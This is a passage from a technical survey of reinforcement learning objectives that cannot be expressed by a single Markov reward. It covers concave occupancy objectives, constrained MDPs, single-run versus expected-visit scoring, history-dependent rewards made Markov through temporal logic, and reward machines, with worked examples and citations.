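| Explore as evenly as possible | $-\sum_{s,a} d(s,a) \ln d(s,a)$, the entropy of $d$ |
| Imitate a demonstrator with occupancy $d_E$ | $-\lVert d - d_E \rVert^2$ |
| Maximize one reward subject to a floor on another | $r_0 \cdot d$ if $r_1 \cdot d \ge c$, otherwise $-\infty$ |
| Do well on the worst of several rewards | $\min_k\, r_k \cdot d$ |

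Entropy is 0 when the agent does one thing all the time and largest when it spreads its time equally over everything. A designer might maximize entropy when she has no task for the agent yet and wants it to see the whole environment. The imitation objective is highest when the agent does each thing as often as the demonstrator did. The last row is maximin again, which *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) uses for an agent that faces the worst of several cost functions.

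A concave objective can also express the watchman's exclusive-or task. Let $n$ be the discounted number of doors he walks past, the count that Miura's thresholds bound, and let $F = -|n - 1|$. The two acceptable policies have counts of 2/3 and 4/3 and score −1/3, while the other two have counts of 0 and 2 and score −1. But the coin-tossing watchman has $n = 1$ and scores 0, higher than all four. Every concave $F$ has this side effect to some degree, because a mixture of two policies always scores at least as well as the worse of them.

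### Two rooms, half the time in each

The smallest example has one state and two actions. At each step the agent chooses room A or room B, and the designer wants it to split its time evenly between them. A stationary policy is a single number $x$, the probability of choosing room A, and its occupancy vector is $(x, 1-x)$ for any discount factor.

A Markov reward consists of two numbers, $r_A$ and $r_B$. The value of policy $x$, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is

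$$x\, r_A + (1-x)\, r_B = r_B + x\,(r_A - r_B)$$

This is a straight line in $x$. If $r_A > r_B$, only $x = 1$ is optimal, and if $r_A < r_B$, only $x = 0$ is. If $r_A = r_B$, every policy is optimal, including the one that never leaves room A. So $x = 1/2$ is optimal only when every other value of $x$ is too. The entropy is 0 at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and peaks at $x = 1/2$, where it equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

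The proof relies on a state that doesn't record which room the agent was in last. If the rooms are states, the designer can give a reward of 1 for switching rooms and 0 for staying, and the only optimal policy alternates. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its shares for the two rooms are 0.526 and 0.474, which is nearly even. But the designer has solved the problem herself by finding an even visiting pattern, and she would have to do this again in every environment. With more rooms and unreliable doors, there may be no such pattern.

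### A reward that changes during learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can still solve the problem if the reward changes during learning. $F$ is almost linear close to the current occupancy, so its slope in each entry works as a reward, $r(s,a) = \partial F / \partial d(s,a)$. For entropy, the slope is $-\ln d(s,a) - 1$. The constant doesn't affect the ranking of policies, so the reward can be $-\ln d(s,a)$, which is highest for the state-action pairs the agent visits least.

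The algorithm keeps a collection of policies. In each round it computes this reward from the collection's average occupancy, trains a new policy to maximize the reward, and adds that policy to the collection. Suppose the first policy in the two-room example chooses room A with probability 0.8.

| Round | Average share of room A | Reward for A | Reward for B | New policy | New average share | New entropy |
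|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 | always B | 0.4 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.51 | always A | 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.92 | always B | 0.45 | 0.688 |

After five rounds, the share is 0.467 and the entropy has risen from 0.500 to 0.691, close to the maximum. This procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe method from optimization. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) credit Hazan and others with introducing the convex problem and solving it with a method of this kind. They also note that an $F$ concave in the occupancy may not be concave in the policy's parameters, so plain gradient steps on a policy need separate justification.

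The agent learns a pure policy in each round, because that round's reward is linear and has a pure optimum. The answer is a mixture because no pure policy splits its time evenly. After three rounds, the mixture contains the starting policy, "always A" once and "always B" twice, with weight 1/4 on each of the four entries. The agent can draw one of the four at the start of a run and stick to it, or use the stationary policy that chooses room A with probability 0.45 at every step. Both have the same occupancy measure.

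The task still can't be expressed by one fixed reward. As the average share approaches 1/2, the rewards for the two rooms both approach 0.693, and under equal rewards all policies tie. A new agent that trains only on the final reward has no reason to split its time, because the even split comes from the reward changing in response to what the agent has done so far. More generally, for any concave, differentiable $F$, the best occupancy $d^*$ is optimal for the fixed reward $\nabla F(d^*)$, since otherwise a small move toward a better policy would raise $F$. But unless $d^*$ is a corner of the polytope, several corners tie with it.

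### The policy player and the reward player

Mutti and colleagues attribute to Zahavy and others the idea of treating this process as a game. For two rooms, one can write the entropy as

$$H(d) = \min_r \left[\, r \cdot d + \ln\left(e^{-r_A} + e^{-r_B}\right) \right]$$

The policy player chooses $d$ to make the bracket large, which for a fixed $r$ is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the reward player chooses $r$ to make it small. If the reward player lowers every reward by the same constant, the logarithm grows by that constant and the bracket doesn't change. The reward player's best reply to $d$ is $r = -\ln d$, up to an additive constant, so the changing reward in the table is this player's sequence of best replies. Other concave functions have a similar formula with a different second term, given by their Fenchel conjugate.

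At the equilibrium of the game, the agent splits its time evenly between the two rooms, and both give the same reward. If the agent shifts to spending 80% of its time in room A while the rewards stay equal, its payoff stays at 0.693. If the reward player responds by changing the rewards to 0.22 for room A and 1.61 for room B, the payoff falls to 0.500. A fixed reward doesn't change in response to the agent, so it gives the agent no incentive to keep splitting its time evenly.

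### Constraints and their prices

Constraints lead to the same difficulty. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes its value under one reward while keeping its values under other rewards above given thresholds. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) motivates this setup with two examples: governments that want to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy going, and autonomous car software that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

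His smallest example can be stated with the two rooms. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 in room A and 0 in room B, but the agent must spend at least half its time in room A. The best policy has $x = 1/2$. The standard way to include the constraint in the reward is to use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which the agent receives as extra reward for each step in room A. The reward then becomes $\lambda - 1$ in room A and stays 0 in room B.

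If $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent never enters room A and violates the constraint. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it never leaves room A and incurs twice the necessary cost. At the optimal multiplier, which is exactly 1, all policies tie. The solution of the constrained problem is then optimal for the combined reward, but so are policies that violate the constraint. Szepesvári calls the argument for combining rewards at the optimal multiplier "seriously flawed" for this reason.

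He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob plays each move with equal probability, she does equally well with any strategy. She should still play each move equally often, because otherwise Bob could change his strategy to exploit hers. In a constrained problem, the multiplier has Bob's role.

An algorithm can therefore adjust the policy and the multiplier together, raising $\lambda$ when the policy violates the constraint and lowering it otherwise. Whether the policy settles can depend on which of the two moves faster. In Szepesvári's simulation of the example, $x$ settled at 1/2 after some oscillation when the updates of $\lambda$ had the larger steps. When the updates of $x$ had the larger steps, $\lambda$ converged but $x$ kept swinging between 0 and 1. He remarks that nearly all the learning papers that use two speeds had given the policy the larger steps.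 His simulation is a single noiseless case, and he lists a proof for his own arrangement as an open problem. He also mentions another remedy, averaging the policies over time as in the entropy example.

In a constrained problem, the optimal policy can also depend on the distribution of starting states, whereas an ordinary problem has a policy that is optimal wherever the agent starts. In one of Szepesvári's examples, moving from the left state to the right one earns 1 under the main reward and −1 under the second, being in the right state earns 1 under both, and the expected value under the second reward must be at least 0. With $\gamma = 0$, an agent that always starts on the left must never move. If it starts on the left only 75% of the time, it may move from there with probability up to 1/3, because the 1 it earns when it starts on the right offsets the −1 for moving.

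The optimal policy may also have to randomize, although with $n$ constraints it never needs to do so in more than $n$ states. Szepesvári concedes that randomness is hard to defend in some applications, because it complicates accountability and explanation. But ruling it out makes the problem harder. A linear program can check whether any policy meets the constraints, while checking whether any deterministic policy does is NP-hard, by a proof he takes from Eugene Feinberg.

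The proof starts from the problem of finding a route through a network of $N$ points that visits every point once and returns to the start. The points become states, the links become actions, and the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves the start. A deterministic policy that returns to the start every $m$ steps has value $1/(1-\gamma^m)$, so a value of exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ means that it visits all $N$ points before returning. An upper and a lower threshold can together require this value. A designer who uses Miura's thresholds for the exclusive-or task and allows only deterministic policies faces the same difficulty.

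Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting unless the designer starts from a problem without such constraints. He still recommends research on single rewards, because the constrained algorithm uses ordinary reinforcement learning as a component. His conclusion about the hypothesis holds for constraints on expected totals. In the account by Bowling and colleagues, these constraints are unusual because they can violate independence, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A designer with such a constraint, like one with a maximin rule, may prefer a coin toss between two policies to either policy for certain. Even a reward with memory can't express this preference.

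She may not really have this preference, though. An agent that picks a room with a single coin toss and stays there for the whole run meets the constraint on average, but in half of its runs it never enters room A.

### Expected visits and visits in a single run

Mutti and colleagues study this gap. The usual objective is $F(\mathbb{E}[d])$, where $d$ is now the vector of visit frequencies in one run and the expectation is over runs. They call it the infinite-trials objective because averaging $d$ over infinitely many runs gives $\mathbb{E}[d]$. The alternative is to score each run and average the scores, $\mathbb{E}[F(d)]$, or to score the average frequencies in each batch of $n$ runs and average those scores.

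The two are equal when $F$ is linear, so the distinction never matters for a Markov reward. For entropy, they can differ greatly. Suppose the agent chooses between the two rooms six times and each step counts equally.

| Policy | Entropy of expected visits | Average entropy of a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once and stay in that room | 0.693 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0.693 | 0.599 |
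| Alternate between the rooms | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The infinite-trials objective gives all three the same score. By Jensen's inequality, the single-run score for a concave function is never higher than the infinite-trials score. (Mutti and colleagues print the inequality in the opposite direction, which is correct for convex costs.) The mixture from the Frank–Wolfe rounds can also score lower on a single run if the agent draws one policy at the start of the run.

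According to Mutti and colleagues, the distinction matters for imitation, exploration, risk aversion and the discovery of diverse skills, but not for ordinary rewards or linear constraints. The claim about constraints is right only if they apply to the average over runs. It doesn't hold for a requirement that every run spend half its time in room A.

How much does an agent lose by optimizing the wrong objective? Mutti and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

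$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S \ln(4T/\delta)}{n}}$$

for $n$ runs of $T$ steps and $S$ states, where $L$ limits how steeply $F$ can change. The useful part is the $\sqrt{n}$, which makes the gap vanish over many runs. For small $n$ the bound carries little information. For one run of six steps with two states, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 119, although such an $F$ can't vary by more than 2. Entropy doesn't meet the condition at all, because its slope is infinite where a share is 0.

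The experiments by Mutti and colleagues are better evidence that the gap can be large. In three deliberately tiny environments, they computed the best policy for each objective and compared the policies over 1,000 runs. For exploration over six steps in three states, the best single-run policy visited the states evenly in every run, while the best policy for expected visits randomized in all three states and sometimes produced uneven runs. The results were similar for a risk-averse investment problem and for imitating an expert who spends a third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. The experiments don't show how often the gap matters in larger environments.

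The single-run objective also changes which tasks the designer can express. If she scores each of the watchman's runs separately with $F = -|n-1|$, the coin-tosser's count $n$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, so he averages −1/2, below the −1/3 that both acceptable policies still score. But a watchman who can keep track of time can get a perfect score by walking past only the first door and checking every one after that, which gives $n = 1$. According to Mutti and colleagues, the infinite-trials version is strong at ordering policies and weak at ordering trajectories, and the single-run version is the reverse. Even the single-run version gives the same score to two trajectories with the same visit frequencies, such as A, B, A, B and A, A, B, B when every step counts equally.

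### Planning for a single run

Stationary policies are enough when the objective depends on expected visits. Santos and colleagues prove that they are not always enough when the objective is applied to the visits in a single run, even with discounting. In some environments a policy that depends on the time step beats every stationary one, and a policy that depends on the history beats every policy that depends only on state and time. In the two-room example, a policy that depends on the time step is enough, because the agent can choose A at even steps and B at odd ones. If one move in ten fails at random, a good agent has to keep track of where it has actually been.

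Adding memory to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary one with a Markov reward. Mutti and colleagues make the whole history the state and give a single reward, $F$ of the final frequencies, at the end of the run. The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. Santos and colleagues replace the history with a running total of discounted visits to each state–action pair. They prove that different histories give different totals, so the number of states stays the same, but the total is easier to store and update.

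The one-to-one match between histories and totals has exceptions. At $\gamma \approx 0.618$, where $\gamma + \gamma^2 = 1$, the sequences A, B, B and B, A, A give the same totals. The match holds for every rational discount factor, including 0.9, but the method doesn't need it because the final score depends only on the totals. Without discounting, shared totals are an advantage, because six choices between two rooms produce 64 histories but only 7 possible counts.

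Finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard. Santos and colleagues show this with the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. The agent passes the numbers one by one and includes or skips each, and its cost is the squared difference between its sum and the target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 10. An agent judged by expected visits can reach zero cost by including each number with probability 2/3, since its expected sum is then 10, but an agent judged by a single run has to include exactly 3 and 7. The cost function is smooth and convex, so requiring $F$ to have those properties doesn't make the problem easy.

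Their practical method is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current state and running total before each action. They used 4,000 simulations per step, a discount factor of 0.9 and ten runs per setting. The table shows some of the costs, and lower is better.

| Task | Random policy | Best policy for expected visits | Tree search for a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
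| Exploration, small example | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Exploration, FrozenLake grid | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, Taxi grid | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Worst of three costs, small example | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

Tree search did better on every task except Taxi imitation, where it tied. On the larger exploration tasks, the policy optimized for expected visits was barely better than random, so most of the improvement over random came from planning for the single run. The method needs a simulator of the environment, and the running total becomes hard to handle when there are many states and actions.

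With discounting, the gap remains even in an endless run. Mutti and colleagues suggest that it closes over infinite horizons, since visit frequencies settle down over time. But at $\gamma = 0.9$ the first ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, so early luck never averages out. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) makes this point in its title, and Santos and colleagues cite it for explicit lower bounds on the gap.

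Single-run objectives include the expected utilities of the previous section, since the return of a run is a linear function of its visits. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that single-run objectives don't include prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people distort probabilities as well as outcomes. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalizes in another way, by replacing the function $F$ with a family of functions indexed by a parameter.

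Averaging scores over runs can still hide the bad runs. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that should explore three rooms evenly but may break down permanently on the way to the third. A cautious robot that alternates between the first two rooms gets the same middling score every time. A bold one usually does better but occasionally does much worse. To compare them, the paper uses the entropic risk measure, $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta z}]$ for a cost $z$, which is close to the average for small $\beta$ and gives more weight to bad runs as $\beta$ grows. Suppose the cautious robot always has a cost of 1, and the bold one has a cost of 0 in 90% of runs and 5 in the rest. The bold robot's average cost is 0.5, so it is preferred when $\beta$ is near 0. At $\beta = 1$ its risk-adjusted cost is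 about 2.76, while the cautious robot's is still 1, so the cautious robot is preferred. The same running total and tree search can optimize this measure to any desired accuracy, given enough simulations.

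## Rewards that depend on history, and how to make them Markov again

The stock of past reward and the running total of visits each add a summary of the past to the state, so that an ordinary Markov reward can express the objective. A general version of this method comes from research on planning, which computes good behavior from a known model of the environment. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, consider a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, no Markov reward can distinguish a requested delivery from an unrequested one. In their method, the designer writes a reward that depends on history, and an algorithm works out what the state must record to make that reward Markov.

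### Rewards on histories

A decision process with non-Markovian rewards has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as an ordinary one, but its reward function assigns a number to every finite history. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_t)\right]$$

The policy may also depend on the history. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) includes the actions in the history, which the watchman's tasks require.

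*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011; first published 2006) gives a two-state example in which the agent earns a reward only the first time it enters one of the states. Adding a bit that records whether the agent has been there before makes the reward Markov and turns the two states into four.

The right bit is easy to find here, but harder to find when several conditions overlap. The designer also cannot list the reward of every history, because there are infinitely many. Bacchus and colleagues solve both problems by writing the reward conditions in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states.

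### Tracking a condition one step at a time

Their logic looks only at the past. Besides "and" and "not", it has the operators "previously" and "since". The formula "$f$ since $g$" is true if $g$ held at some step up to now and $f$ has held at every step after it. With these, the designer can reward the first delivery after each request:

> coffee now, and previously (no coffee since a request)

The part in parentheses is true when a request is outstanding. The agent can keep track of this without the whole history. A request is outstanding now if someone is asking now, or if there is no coffee now and a request was outstanding one step ago.

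| Step | Event | Request outstanding afterwards? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No | 0 |
| 1 | Request | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | None | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | Coffee | No | 1 |
| 4 | Coffee | No | 0 |

Whether a formula in this logic is true now depends only on the current state and on which of its subformulas were true one step ago. A formula has finitely many subformulas, so their truth values are a finite memory. The algorithm adds these values to the state, gives each expanded state the reward its formulas specify, and passes the expanded problem to any standard solver. The solver returns a policy over expanded states. To follow it in the original environment, the agent updates the truth values at each step and looks up the action.

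### Why solving the expanded process is enough

Bacchus and colleagues define when an expanded process is equivalent to the original one. Thiébaux and colleagues' version requires a map from expanded states to original states that meets four conditions:

1. The expanded start state maps to the original start state.
2. Each expanded state has the same available actions as the original state it maps to.
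3. If the original process can move from $s$ to $s'$, then every expanded version of $s$ has exactly one version of $s'$ as its successor, and each action leads there with the same probability as in the original.
4. Along matching histories, the two processes give the same reward at every step.

By the theorem, any policy for the expanded process has the same value as the history-dependent policy it defines for the original. Each original history corresponds to exactly one history in the expanded process, with the same probability and rewards, so the expected returns are equal. An optimal policy for the expanded process is also optimal for the original, even among history-dependent policies, because any such policy can also run in the expanded process, where the reward is Markov and some stationary policy is optimal.

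### The watchman remembers his last action

For the exclusive-or task, the memory can be the watchman's last action, which is "nothing yet", $a_1$ or $a_2$. This gives five expanded states, because "nothing yet" occurs only at the start. The reward is 1 whenever his action differs from his last one.

At $\gamma = 0.5$, the policies $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ earn nothing at the first step and 1 at every later step, so their value is 1. The policies $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ never earn anything. The reward therefore meets even the equal criterion. It also excludes the coin-tossing watchman, whose value is 1/2. No number of Markov rewards with thresholds could exclude him.

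An even smaller memory is enough if it records what the watchman did at the first door only while he is at the second. This gives three expanded states, and the reward is 1 if he does the opposite at the second door. But a watchman who picks a door at random each round does as well under this reward as one who always checks the same door, so the designer needs the five-state version if she cares about the difference.

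The three-state version also allows a separate reward for each of the four pairs of actions, so the designer can produce all 24 strict rankings of the four policies, while a Markov reward on the original states produces only 8. In any environment with a fixed start and no randomness, a history-dependent reward can likewise produce any ranking of the deterministic stationary policies that behave differently. Each of these policies produces a single trajectory, and the trajectories of any two diverge within the first $|S|$ steps, so the designer can give no reward before then and afterwards give each trajectory any reward. A history-dependent reward can also express any trajectory ordering, by giving each sequence a reward at the last step based on its rank.

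### Moving in one direction on a five-by-five grid

The task "always move in the same direction" needs six memory values: "no move yet", one for each of the four directions, and "has turned". The reward is −1 at the step where the agent first changes direction and 0 otherwise. An agent that never turns has a value of 0, and one that first turns at step $t$ has a value of $-\gamma^t$, so every straight run has a higher value than every run that turns.

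With 25 cells and six memory values, there are at most 150 expanded states. If the agent starts in the center and stays put when it moves into a wall, it can reach only 34 of them: the start, two cells for each remembered direction, and all 25 cells after a turn. If it can start anywhere, it can reach 130. By comparison, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible sequences of ten moves.

### What memory does not repair

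The reward now expresses the task as behavior, but still not as a set of four policies. From a fixed start in the center, "always right" visits only three cells. A policy that goes right in those three cells can do anything in the other 22, so $4^{22}$ policies behave identically. Over all four directions, about 70 trillion policies tie for the best value. No reward can separate policies that behave identically, however much history it uses, because they produce the same histories. Enlarging the state also adds ties. In the watchman's five-state process, 8 of the 32 deterministic policies are optimal, but they produce only two behaviors. The rest of their differences are in what they do in combinations of door and memory that never occur.

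One might expect that letting the agent start in any cell would remove these ties, since every policy then visits every cell. It removes some, but not all. Let policy A go right in the top row and left in every other row, and let policy B do the opposite. If moves never fail, neither policy ever turns during a run. From any given cell, one of them produces the run of "always right" and the other the run of "always left". So for every reward, including history-dependent ones,

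$$V^A + V^B = V^{\text{right}} + V^{\text{left}}$$

By the same exclusive-or equation, "always right" and "always left" can't both earn more reward than A and B. If the designer wants every run to be straight, A and B are acceptable and the reward with memory expresses her task. If she wants the same direction from every starting cell, no reward can express her task, because the requirement is about how different runs compare and the agent is rewarded for each run separately.

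Nor does memory help with maximin over expected totals or with modal tasks.

### Three ways to write the condition

The size of the expanded process depends on the language for the conditions and on how the algorithm translates them.

The simplest way to make a reward written in past-looking logic Markov is to store the truth of every subformula in the state, which could multiply the number of states by as much as $2^n$ for a formula with $n$ subformulas. A more careful version by Bacchus and colleagues first works out which subformulas can still affect a reward from each original state. For example, if the agent earns a reward when $q$ is true and $p$ was true two steps earlier, there is nothing left to track in a state from which $q$ can never become true. This first pass can itself take time and space exponential in the length of the formulas. Later, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian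 Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) added the subformulas as extra variables to a compact description of the environment, for solvers that never list the states one by one.

**Future-looking logic with a reward symbol.** Thiébaux and colleagues use formulas about what will happen, with a dollar sign that means "the agent receives the reward now". "No coffee until there is coffee and \$" rewards only the first coffee. The part of the formula that remains serves as the memory. While there is no coffee, the formula stays the same. When coffee arrives, the algorithm checks whether the formula could still hold without a reward. It couldn't, so the agent gets the reward and the formula drops out. A search algorithm can update the formula during the search and build only the expanded states it explores. The resulting state space is as small as possible without looking ahead,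 which Thiébaux and colleagues call blind minimal. The disadvantage is that a designer can write a formula that makes no sense, such as one that gives a reward now if $p$ holds at the next step. The algorithm detects the mistake and reports an error only when the formula becomes impossible to satisfy.

**Logic over finite traces.** Brafman and colleagues use a logic that combines temporal operators with regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. It can express conditions that the past-looking logic can't, such as "an even number of steps, all with $p$ true". An algorithm turns each formula into a finite automaton, which moves between finitely many internal states as it reads the history. The algorithm then adds the automaton's current state to the environment's state. In the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, though Brafman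 and colleagues say it is usually manageable. The designer can add a new reward condition by adding one more automaton, without changing the rest.

| Translation | Size of the expanded process | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Past-looking, every subformula | Often far larger than necessary | Little practical use |
| Past-looking, relevant subformulas only | Usually minimal, after a costly first pass | Solvers that list every state |
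| Past-looking, extra variables | Not minimal, but the solver can ignore irrelevant variables | Solvers for compact descriptions |
| Future-looking with a reward symbol | Minimal without looking ahead | Heuristic search from the start state |
| Finite traces | Minimal automaton for each condition | Either listing every state or searching |

Brafman and colleagues prove that the whole expanded process is minimal if each automaton is. The proof assumes that the state must always show separately which conditions are true, but it need not when two conditions give the same reward. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 at the step after it opens a door and 1 at the step after it switches on a light. The two automata distinguish a robot that has just done only the first from one that has just done only the second, although their future rewards are identical. Thiébaux and colleagues found the same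 weakness in the minimal past-looking translation.

### Which translation is fastest

*Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gretton, Price and Thiébaux, 2012, first appeared in 2003) reports the first experimental comparison of such methods. The comparison predates the finite-trace method, for which Brafman and colleagues report no experiments. It used four hand-made environments with up to 12 true-or-false propositions, as well as random environments. The type of reward mattered much more than the transitions.

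| Reward condition, with $n$ propositions | Growth of the minimal expanded process | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $n$ are true for the first time | Constant factor | Extra variables, after excluding unreachable states | Relevant subformulas only |
| The $n$ become true in sequence from the start | Proportional to $n$ | Future-looking | Extra variables |
| Two neighboring propositions are true at successive steps | Polynomial in $n$ | Extra variables | Future-looking |
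| All $n$ were true $n$ steps ago | Proportional to $2^n$ | Extra variables | Relevant subformulas only |

The method with extra variables was nearly always the fastest until it ran out of memory. The future-looking method did better on long sequences of events, because the past-looking methods split the formula into pieces and must then recover the order of events. Storing every subformula was often ten times slower than storing only the relevant ones. Rewriting a formula in an equivalent but longer form slowed every method.

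For rewards with a trigger and a goal, such as a request followed by coffee, Gretton and colleagues recommend the future-looking method if the trigger is unlikely or difficult to reach, and extra variables if the goal is. They caution that their environments were artificial. Thiébaux and colleagues later tested the methods on an elevator problem with a reward for each passenger delivered. Extra variables were again fastest on small problems but soon ran out of memory, and the future-looking method eventually became the fastest. Each data point in that test came from a single random problem.

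### What the memory costs a learner

Abel and colleagues restrict their study to Markov rewards partly because general history-based rewards suffer from the curse of dimensionality, since a learner can see only a tiny fraction of the possible histories. This problem arises for arbitrary functions of history, but a reward that depends on history only through a small memory avoids it.

Rewards that sound similar can need very different amounts of memory. A reward for coffee at most once every 20 steps needs only a counter, with 21 values, of the steps since the last coffee, rewarded or not. A reward at every step that comes exactly 20 steps after a coffee needs a record of which of the last 20 steps had coffee, which has about a million possible values. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that the second kind of condition makes even the minimal expanded process exponentially large. Some conditions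 need unlimited memory, such as a reward for taking equally many steps to the left and to the right.

Learning also raises problems that planning doesn't. The agent has to know its memory value at every step. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) assumes that it does, either because it observes the value or because it knows the automaton and can update the value itself. An agent that isn't given the reward condition has to infer from experience what to remember. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) credits Abadi and Brafman (2020) with the first method for learning and solving regular decision processes, a related class of problems in which a finite automaton can also track the relevant history. Late rewards are another problem. Brafman and colleagues note that an agent may get nothing until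 it completes a long sequence, and they suggest, as future work, giving part of the reward earlier to guide learning.

### Whether a larger state changes the problem

Expanding the state changes the question that Abel and colleagues ask, and it can make the answer trivial. If the state is the whole history, every history-dependent reward is Markov, so showing that a task is expressible in some expanded state is not very informative. The number of memory values the task needs is more informative. The exclusive-or task needs three, moving in one direction needs six, and no finite number is enough for taking equal numbers of steps left and right.

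In practice, the agent must also be able to use the memory. The coffee robot's best policy is to fetch coffee only when a request is outstanding, and a controller that chooses actions from the original state alone can't follow it. The watchman can carry out his best policies, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, without memory because both are stationary on the original two states, but he may still need memory to learn them. Suppose he receives the reward for doing the opposite of his last action but sees only which door he is at. As long as he acts at random at the first door, checking and skipping at the second each earn 1/2 on average at that step, so that reward gives him no reason to prefer either.

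## Reward machines

The finite-trace method of the previous section builds an automaton from a formula, but a designer can also write the automaton directly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines for this purpose, and to speed up learning, in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. Most learning algorithms treat the reward function as a black box that the agent can learn about only by acting. But in most applications a person has programmed that function, so Toro Icarte and colleagues propose giving the agent the program.

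### Definition and a sample run

A reward machine has four parts:

- a finite set $U$ of machine states, with a start state $u_0$ and possibly some terminal states
- a labeling function $L(s,a,s')$, which lists the events that occur when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and lands in $s'$
- a transition function $\delta_u(u,\ell)$, which gives the next machine state after the events $\ell$
- a reward output $\delta_r$

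*Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) gives two versions of the output. In the general version, $\delta_r(u)$ is a Markov reward function that applies while the machine is in state $u$. In the simple version, $\delta_r(u,\ell)$ is a single number.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) uses a delivery task as its example. An agent on a grid has to find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, then carry the ore to a market. Gold earns a reward of 1 and platinum 1.1. Stepping into a trap ends the episode with no reward. The reward machine has five states: start, equipped, carrying gold, carrying platinum, and finished. Events that don't matter in the current state leave it unchanged, so finding gold before the equipment has no effect.

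| Step | Event | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Start | 0 |
| 2 | Equipment found | Equipped | 0 |
| 3 | None | Equipped | 0 |
| 4 | Platinum found | Carrying platinum | 0 |
| 5 | None | Carrying platinum | 0 |
| 6 | None | Carrying platinum | 0 |
| 7 | Market reached | Finished | 1.1 |

The published run prints a final reward of 1, but the machine's rule gives 1.1. A Markov reward on grid positions would have to be the same at the market whatever the agent was carrying.

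### The product of machine and environment

As in the expanded processes of the previous section, the agent works with an enlarged state, the pair $(s,u)$ of environment state and machine state. From $(s,u)$, action $a$ leads to $(s',u')$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ if $u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))$, and with probability 0 otherwise. The reward is $\delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'))$. It depends only on the current pair, the action and the next environment state, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. A grid of 50 cells and the five machine states give 250 pairs.

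Rens and Raskin prove in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) that every strategy has the same expected value in this product as in the original environment with the machine attached. An agent that tracks the machine state therefore needs no other memory.

The agent must see the machine state, though. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) trained agents for 1,000 episodes to visit four letters on a grid in a fixed order, with any letter out of order counting as failure. Agents that saw the machine state learned to succeed every time. Agents that received the same verdicts without the machine state did not learn the task reliably, because whether moving to the letter C was right depended on a history they couldn't see.

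### Replaying each experience for every machine state

Knowing the machine also lets the agent learn more from each step. Suppose it walks onto the market before it has found anything. It earns 0, but it can work out from the machine that the same move would have earned 1 if it were carrying gold and 1.1 if it were carrying platinum. Where the move leads does not depend on the machine state, so these imagined experiences have the right probabilities, and the agent can train on all of them.

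The 2018 algorithm does this with Q-learning. It keeps one table of estimates $Q_u(s,a)$ for each machine state $u$, and after each step from $s$ to $s'$ it moves every table's entry toward

$$\delta_r(u,\ell) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{u'}(s',a'), \qquad u' = \delta_u(u,\ell)$$

Each step in the delivery task therefore updates four tables, one for each unfinished machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that each update is an ordinary Q-learning update in the product, so the algorithm converges to an optimal policy when the tables are finite. They contrast this guarantee with hierarchical reinforcement learning, which learns separate policies for subtasks.

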